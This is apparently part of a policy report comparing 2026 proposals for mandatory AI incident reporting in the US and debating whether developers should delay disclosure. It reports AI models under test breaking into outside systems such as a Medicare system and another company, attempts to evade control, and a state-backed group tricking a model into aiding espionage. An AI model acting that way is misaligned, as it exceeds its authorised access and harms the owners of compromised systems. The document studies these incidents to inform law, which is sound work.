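A developer that has told the government should not assume that the government will tell everyone else. The Australian documents show the security chief of Services Australia planning to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about Medicare "without mutual agreement", while staff in the minister's office worried that the company would go public. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Officials spent much of that time checking their systems, which justifies a short silence, but their worry about who would announce the breach first does not.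 Tews, who wants industry to lead and government to follow quickly, would not expect better of an agency, though here the company had been slower than the officials.

### Whether candour weakens the demand for law

The remaining argument for waiting is that if developers warn people voluntarily, legislators may conclude that no law is necessary. The public would then depend on warnings that developers could stop giving. A developer that wants a mandate might therefore do more good by waiting and letting everyone see how bad things are without one.

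Economists have studied how firms forestall regulation by behaving well. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this a potentially strong strategy, in which an industry shows legislators that it can police itself. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled when it succeeds. In their model, consumers need effort to organise and press for a law, and firms can deter them by voluntarily doing enough that the law would no longer be worth that effort.

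Suppose a reporting law would give the public protection worth 10, and campaigning for it would cost the public 4. If developers already provide warnings worth v, the law would add only 10 − v. The public campaigns when 10 − v is greater than 4, so developers can prevent the law by providing warnings worth 6. The public then has 6, the same as it would have had from the law after the cost of the campaign (10 − 4). Developers are better off because providing warnings worth 6 is less of a burden than providing warnings worth 10.

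So voluntary conduct can replace a law without leaving the public worse off, but only if the warnings continue after legislators lose interest, as a statute would until it was repealed. The public must also judge their value correctly. If people believe the warnings are worth 6 when they are worth 2, nobody campaigns for a law and the public loses 4. Something like this may have happened with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme. King and Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing pollution more slowly than comparable firms outside it.

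Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on American releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Where membership grew, firms cut their releases. In the example, a better-organised public might pay only 1 for a campaign, and developers would then have to provide warnings worth 9 to prevent a law. The data came from an emissions inventory that federal law required factories to complete, which allowed outsiders to measure the firms' voluntary cuts.

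While a factory that installs a filter makes the pollution problem smaller, a developer that announces a dangerous model reveals how large the misuse problem is, and may convince people that a law would be worth 15 instead of 10. With voluntary warnings still worth 6, the law would add 9, well above the cost of a campaign. Voluntary warnings can therefore strengthen or weaken the demand for a law, and the theory alone isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

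The evidence from 2026 is mixed, but it leans towards voluntary warnings strengthening support for a legal requirement. After the Mythos warning, the White House considered making developers submit their models for vetting, a sharp change from its earlier hands-off approach, but in June it settled for a voluntary scheme. In September six chief executives signed a voluntary accord with the president, and by December Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. Just Security's account from April, before most of these events, describes frontier AI bills stalling for reasons including partisanship, a dispute over whether federal law should override state laws, and fear of losing to China. This weakens the argument that well-behaved companies had made compulsion look unnecessary.

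Voluntary disclosure did not satisfy campaigners either. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told the Senate in September that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts required a strong response. They called the developers' recent transparency promises a step forward, but said the promises would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In Australia, the Medicare breach gave the government another argument for the AI safety legislation it was considering for 2027, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome compulsory reporting. Kwon said a legal framework would set "clear expectations", because the company had been trying to invent a standard for its voluntary actions.

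Both demands for law followed unauthorised acts by models, and people were angry partly because the news came late. Prompt disclosure might have made them less angry. A developer that discloses quickly could therefore end up with a weaker law than one that hides incidents and gets caught, as supporters of waiting fear. That is still a bad reason to stay silent, because the owner of a compromised system would bear a definite risk now, without being asked, so that legislators might pass a better law later. A developer that wants a mandate can warn the people in danger and also lobby for the law, as OpenAI was doing in Australia by October.

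## Proposed reporting laws compared

Five competing proposals would make frontier developers report dangers to the federal government or to Congress, but none was law as of December 2026. Two are complete bills in the House of Representatives. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June to give the government "the information needed to act quickly", according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the broader *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July.

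The other three proposals are less definite. Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has published a framework that includes compulsory incident reports (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). House Democratic committee leaders have simply asked five developers to report incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them (Legal 500, *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, 2026).

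In this table, a dash marks a point that these commentaries do not cover.

| | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Cantwell's framework | House Democrats' request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Dangerous capabilities, attempts to evade control, theft of weights, near misses | Critical safety incidents, defined more broadly than in state law | Major safety incidents | Material incidents, including dangerous cyber capabilities and loss of control | Misalignment and safety incidents |
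| Deadline | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours for outside evaluators who find an imminent risk | Promptly | 48 hours |
| Recipient | Commerce Department, which informs leaders in Congress | Commerce, plus state attorneys general who opt in; police if lives are at risk | Commerce | – | Congress |
| Publication | None | Safety framework, report on each new model, redacted audits | Safety plans, reports on new models | – | – |
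| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Access limited to officials who need it; an express exemption only for some audit material | – | – | – |
| Protection for those who report | Courts and regulators mostly cannot use a report against the developer | None for developers; immunity for licensed auditors | Protection for whistleblowers | – | – |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day | $1 million a day | – | – | None |
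| Effect on state law | Leaves it in force | Overrides it on transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides some of it | Probably lets stricter laws stand | None |

Three cases show how much these differences matter. In the first, a model crosses its developer's cyber threshold in an internal test and nothing else happens. In the second, a state-backed group misuses an account to attack other organisations. In the third, a model under test breaks into another company.

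| | Threshold crossed in a test | Misuse by a state-backed group | Break-in during a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran's bill | Commerce, within 7 days | Commerce, within 7 days, if the attack reveals a dangerous capability | Commerce, within 7 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce, probably in a quarterly summary; the public, on release | Nobody, unless the harm is catastrophic | Commerce, within 72 hours, if it counts as loss of control |
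| Anthropic's draft | The public, when a new model comes out | Commerce, if the incident is major | Commerce, if the incident is major |
| Cantwell's framework | Reported promptly | Reported promptly if a critical safeguard failed | Reported promptly as loss of control |
| House Democrats' request | Probably nobody | Congress, within 48 hours, if it counts as a safety incident | Congress, within 48 hours |

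### A threshold crossed in a test

Moran's bill covers the first case most directly. It requires a report on capabilities, even unused ones, that could "materially enable or accelerate offensive cyber operations" against important systems, if their scale, speed or sophistication could seriously endanger national security or public safety.

The developer would still have some room to stay silent. Its duty begins when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that the model has such a capability, and OpenAI said only that it could not rule one out for GPT-5.3-Codex. The bill also does not require testing, so a developer that did not test for the capability would have nothing to report. And it covers only models that the Commerce Secretary has designated. If the Secretary designates every model above some level of capability, the law would cover a new one at once, but if he lists models by name, an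 unreleased model could stay outside the law until he learned of it.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but it doesn't count crossing a threshold as an incident. As in California, a developer could argue that the summary doesn't have to cover what criminals might do with a model after its release. The public report required when a model is released would cover more than California's, because the act counts expert help with a "cyber weapon" as a possible catastrophic risk even when a person directs the attack. But the act doesn't define a cyber weapon. A developer that releases a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons could postpone the public report if it sends the report to Commerce. Anthropic could probably have used that exception for Mythos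 Preview.

The largest developers would have less control over what Commerce learned. They would have to hire a licensed auditor with access to their staff and records. At least every six months, the auditor would report to Commerce and the developer at the same time. If a new capability overturned an earlier finding that the developer was managing its risks adequately, the auditor would have seven days to tell Commerce. This is the only arrangement in either House bill that could reveal a dangerous capability against the developer's wishes. The audits would start slowly, since developers would have a year to hire an auditor after Commerce licensed the first one that could take on a client.

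A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would instead require developers to give the National Security Agency access to the most powerful models for 30 days, and possibly another 30, before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Officials would then see the models' capabilities directly, but they would not see models that developers never release.

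### Misuse by a state-backed group

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is the natural test for the second case. The FRONTIER Act would not have required Anthropic to report it. The attackers broke into a handful of organisations, so the harm was far below the act's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is the same as in the state laws. They didn't steal the model's weights, and it would be a stretch to say that customers tricking a model into obeying them was a "loss of control".

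Moran's bill doesn't list misuse as a trigger either, but the campaign would probably have qualified in another way. Attackers' success in using a model for most of the tactical work of an espionage operation is strong evidence that the model can accelerate such operations. Anthropic would then have had a week to tell the Commerce Department, rather than the roughly two months it took to publish, and the department could have alerted American targets.

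A developer that had already reported the capability would have to file a supplementary report when material new information appears. News that spies are using the model surely counts, but the bill sets no fixed deadline for these reports. The Secretary could close this gap by adding misuse to the list of triggers.

The near-miss clause also helps, because it covers serious incidents that were likely to happen and were avoided only for reasons unconnected with the developer's safeguards, such as an incompetent user. Claude sometimes gave the attackers using it passwords that didn't work. If a campaign failed for that reason, the developer would arguably have to report it, because luck had prevented the damage.

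### A break-in during a test

The five proposals come closest to agreeing on the third case. Moran's bill covers a model's attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems. It excludes behaviour that arises solely from an evaluation designed to provoke it, but only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate how it would act in production. A developer could invoke this exclusion by arguing that a hacking test is meant to produce hacking. That argument would be weak if the model attacked a real company that the testers had not chosen as a target, and it would fail if customers were already using the model.

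The FRONTIER Act drops state law's requirement that a loss of control injure somebody to be reportable, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the act's sponsors, called that breach "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement from Rep. Trahan's office. But the act would send the report to officials in confidence.

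It also leaves "loss of control" undefined. Thallam argues that the summer's failures came from faulty test environments that long-established security standards could have prevented, not from models outsmarting the people in charge of them. A developer could use the same analysis to deny that it had lost control, since the model did what the testers asked in an environment they had failed to secure. Moran's wording is better here because it depends on what the model tried to access.

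Google learned of the Gemini break-ins at the end of July, so either bill would have required it to report them to the Commerce Department in early August, more than a month before the public found out. The bills would have helped less with the Medicare breach, because OpenAI took up to 55 days to find it. OpenAI had found the breach by 12 August, so it would have had to report it by 15 August under the FRONTIER Act or by 19 August under Moran's bill.

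Neither bill would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. That omission is serious because the owner of a compromised system is the one party that can certainly act on the news. The FRONTIER Act might make it harder for officials to pass the news on, because it restricts the reports to personnel with a specific need to know. Both House bills would keep prompt public warnings voluntary in all three cases, along with forecasts about future models and lists of technical traces for other possible victims.

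### Capability or harm as the trigger

A rule that requires reports only after harm occurs is easier to apply, but the reports come too late for the first victims. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the FRONTIER Act's four reporting triggers do not require harm. The fourth, which would cover ordinary cyber misuse, does require it.

The reporting trigger in Moran's bill applies early but is hard to limit. By late 2026 most new frontier models could speed up some attacks on important software, so a cautious developer might report every release, including minor updates. Commerce would then have to separate the alarming reports from the routine ones. The bill directs the Secretary to minimize ambiguity and unnecessary burdens but leaves him to work out how, which is the hardest part of the drafting. He could, for example, ask for a new report only when a model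 passes a named test that its predecessor failed.

### A short notice first, a full report later

Under both House bills, developers would report an incident before they understand what happened. The FRONTIER Act lets them amend the report later, and its sponsors shortened the deadline from the 15 days in an earlier draft. Moran's bill directs the Secretary to design the rules for cases where important facts are still missing. Developers would report whatever they know about the incident, the date they discovered it, the suspected attacker and the safeguard that failed, then supplement the report later.

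This takes away OpenAI's stated reason for its delay over Medicare, that it wanted to understand more of the facts. First reports will often be wrong. Anthropic had to correct its public claim about the speed of the espionage campaign within a day. An error in a confidential notice does less damage than one in a headline, which is a good reason to send officials a quick report and publish a more careful one later. Neither bill requires a public report on incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress and the president would get a yearly anonymised summary, starting by January 2028.

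Daily penalties give the deadlines in Moran's bill and the FRONTIER Act more force than California's. If OpenAI had sent its Medicare report to Commerce on 10 September, the day it wrote to Services Australia, it would have been 22 days late under Moran's bill, with a maximum fine of $44 million, and 26 days late under the FRONTIER Act, with a maximum fine of $26 million. Both fines would still be small compared with the revenue of a company like Anthropic.

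### Safe harbours

Moran's bill contains a broad safe harbour, meaning protection from specified penalties for firms that report. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it in a civil, criminal or administrative case, and no government could use its contents to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. The bill makes exceptions for enforcing the reporting rule itself and for preventing danger to the public. A victim could still sue using facts obtained elsewhere.

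If a developer reports that its model broke into a hospital's network, a hospital with good logs may be able to prove the intrusion without the report, but one that never noticed anything cannot. The safe harbour would be fairer to victims if developers had to tell them what the model did to their systems to qualify for protection. Withholding some of the protection from late reports would also be sensible. As the bill stands, a developer that waited for months could be fined for the delay but would otherwise keep the same immunity.

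Two of the bill's clauses also conflict. One forbids Commerce from regulating the developer, and the other allows it to prevent a danger. If Commerce restricted a model after reading the developer's report, it would be doing both. A developer that remembered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 could not rule out that an honest report would lead Commerce to restrict its own model.

The FRONTIER Act has no safe harbour for developers. It would let state attorneys general receive the reports and sue over violations of the reporting rules, so a nervous developer might write as little as it could. The act would, however, protect developers by limiting how the federal government could halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have to describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, and a first order would expire within 45 days. The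 government could not use any other federal power on those grounds. In June the department gave Anthropic a letter without detailed reasons. Under the act it would have had to give them, though a future administration might avoid the procedure by citing some other ground, such as foreign access.

A safe harbour for incident reports matters more if Congress also expands liability, because without one a developer's own report could become the plaintiff's best evidence. Crowell & Moring list two proposals, one of them from Trahan, that would let people sue developers for hacking by AI agents.

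Employees may also need protection. Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026), in *US Federal*, noted that the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act protected whistleblowers. Anthropic's draft does too, but the act as introduced does not.

### Who can change the rules

Moran's bill gives the Commerce Secretary 180 days to decide which models it covers and lets him add new kinds of reportable incident later. It could therefore keep up with the technology, but an unwilling Secretary could designate very few models, and no developer would have to report anything until he acted.

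The FRONTIER Act defines the reportable incidents and main thresholds in the statute itself, which makes them harder to neglect but also more difficult to correct. Commerce could raise the threshold of 10^26 computing operations but not lower it. It would have to consider efficiency improvements when raising the threshold, even though they are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power. Commerce would have more freedom over safety frameworks. It would set minimum requirements for them and review these every year, so developers could no longer satisfy the law with a framework that committed them to very little.

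The proposals also differ on whether states may require more of developers. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on them in the areas it covers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

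The ban on state rules would take effect on enactment, but the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its reporting system. Until it does, developers might not have to report incidents to anyone in the United States. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, supports the act but wants state laws to remain until their replacements are ready, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

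### The administration and the Utah bill

The White House opposed even the mild reporting duties proposed in Utah. Early in 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, sponsored HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans, required developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

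An administration that wants one national rule could oppose a state bill without opposing a federal one. But this administration has not backed a federal mandate either, and its order of 2 June expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Despite the letter, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. This suggests that supporting such a bill is not a serious handicap among Republican voters, at least in one Utah district.

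### What the developers want

Anthropic based its draft on a framework it published in June. According to Baker Botts, that framework covers a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The second test would cover a laboratory that spends heavily but sells nothing. The FRONTIER Act treats a developer as large only if it has both the revenue and the spending, so such a laboratory would have to report incidents but not publish a framework of its own.

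Anthropic accepts mandatory tests and incident reports, but its draft would sharply limit what the government could do with the results. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, and no other agency could suspend it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that rule because it lost its newest product for 18 days in June. The public also has an interest in it, because developers will report more readily if they trust how the government will respond.

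OpenAI has asked for common rules in the United States and told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting. A single federal law could free both companies from several state regimes and would also bind their rivals, so their support doesn't prove that they are acting in the public interest. But it weakens the claim that reporting duties are unworkable, because both companies would have to comply with them.

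### Prospects after the November elections

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Both House bills will lapse when the old Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The new House majority could pass a reporting law without any Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. If President Trump vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Legal 500 concludes that AI bills will need either support from both parties or a place in legislation that Congress must pass, such as the annual defence bill.

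That favours the FRONTIER Act, but its bipartisan support is now less certain. Trahan has been rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws survive and developers report more kinds of incident. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version would address the states' main complaint but make Republican votes harder to win. Moran's narrower bill avoids that dispute because it leaves state law alone. Moran will also co-chair a new cross-party caucus on AI safety.

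Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which gives her framework a better chance of becoming a bill. It would replace the outgoing Republican leaders' talks with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, about a duty of care for developers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that nobody had published a text from those talks, and that Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, had said the work was about biological or nuclear threats. Cantwell's list, by contrast, includes dangerous cyber capabilities.

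The request for reports within 48 hours is voluntary, but it may have an effect before any of the bills do, because the committee leaders who made it will be able to issue subpoenas from January. A subpoena can compel a developer to hand over records of past incidents, though it is a poor substitute for a standing duty to report new ones. Developers that ignored the request in 2026 would have to explain why at a hearing.
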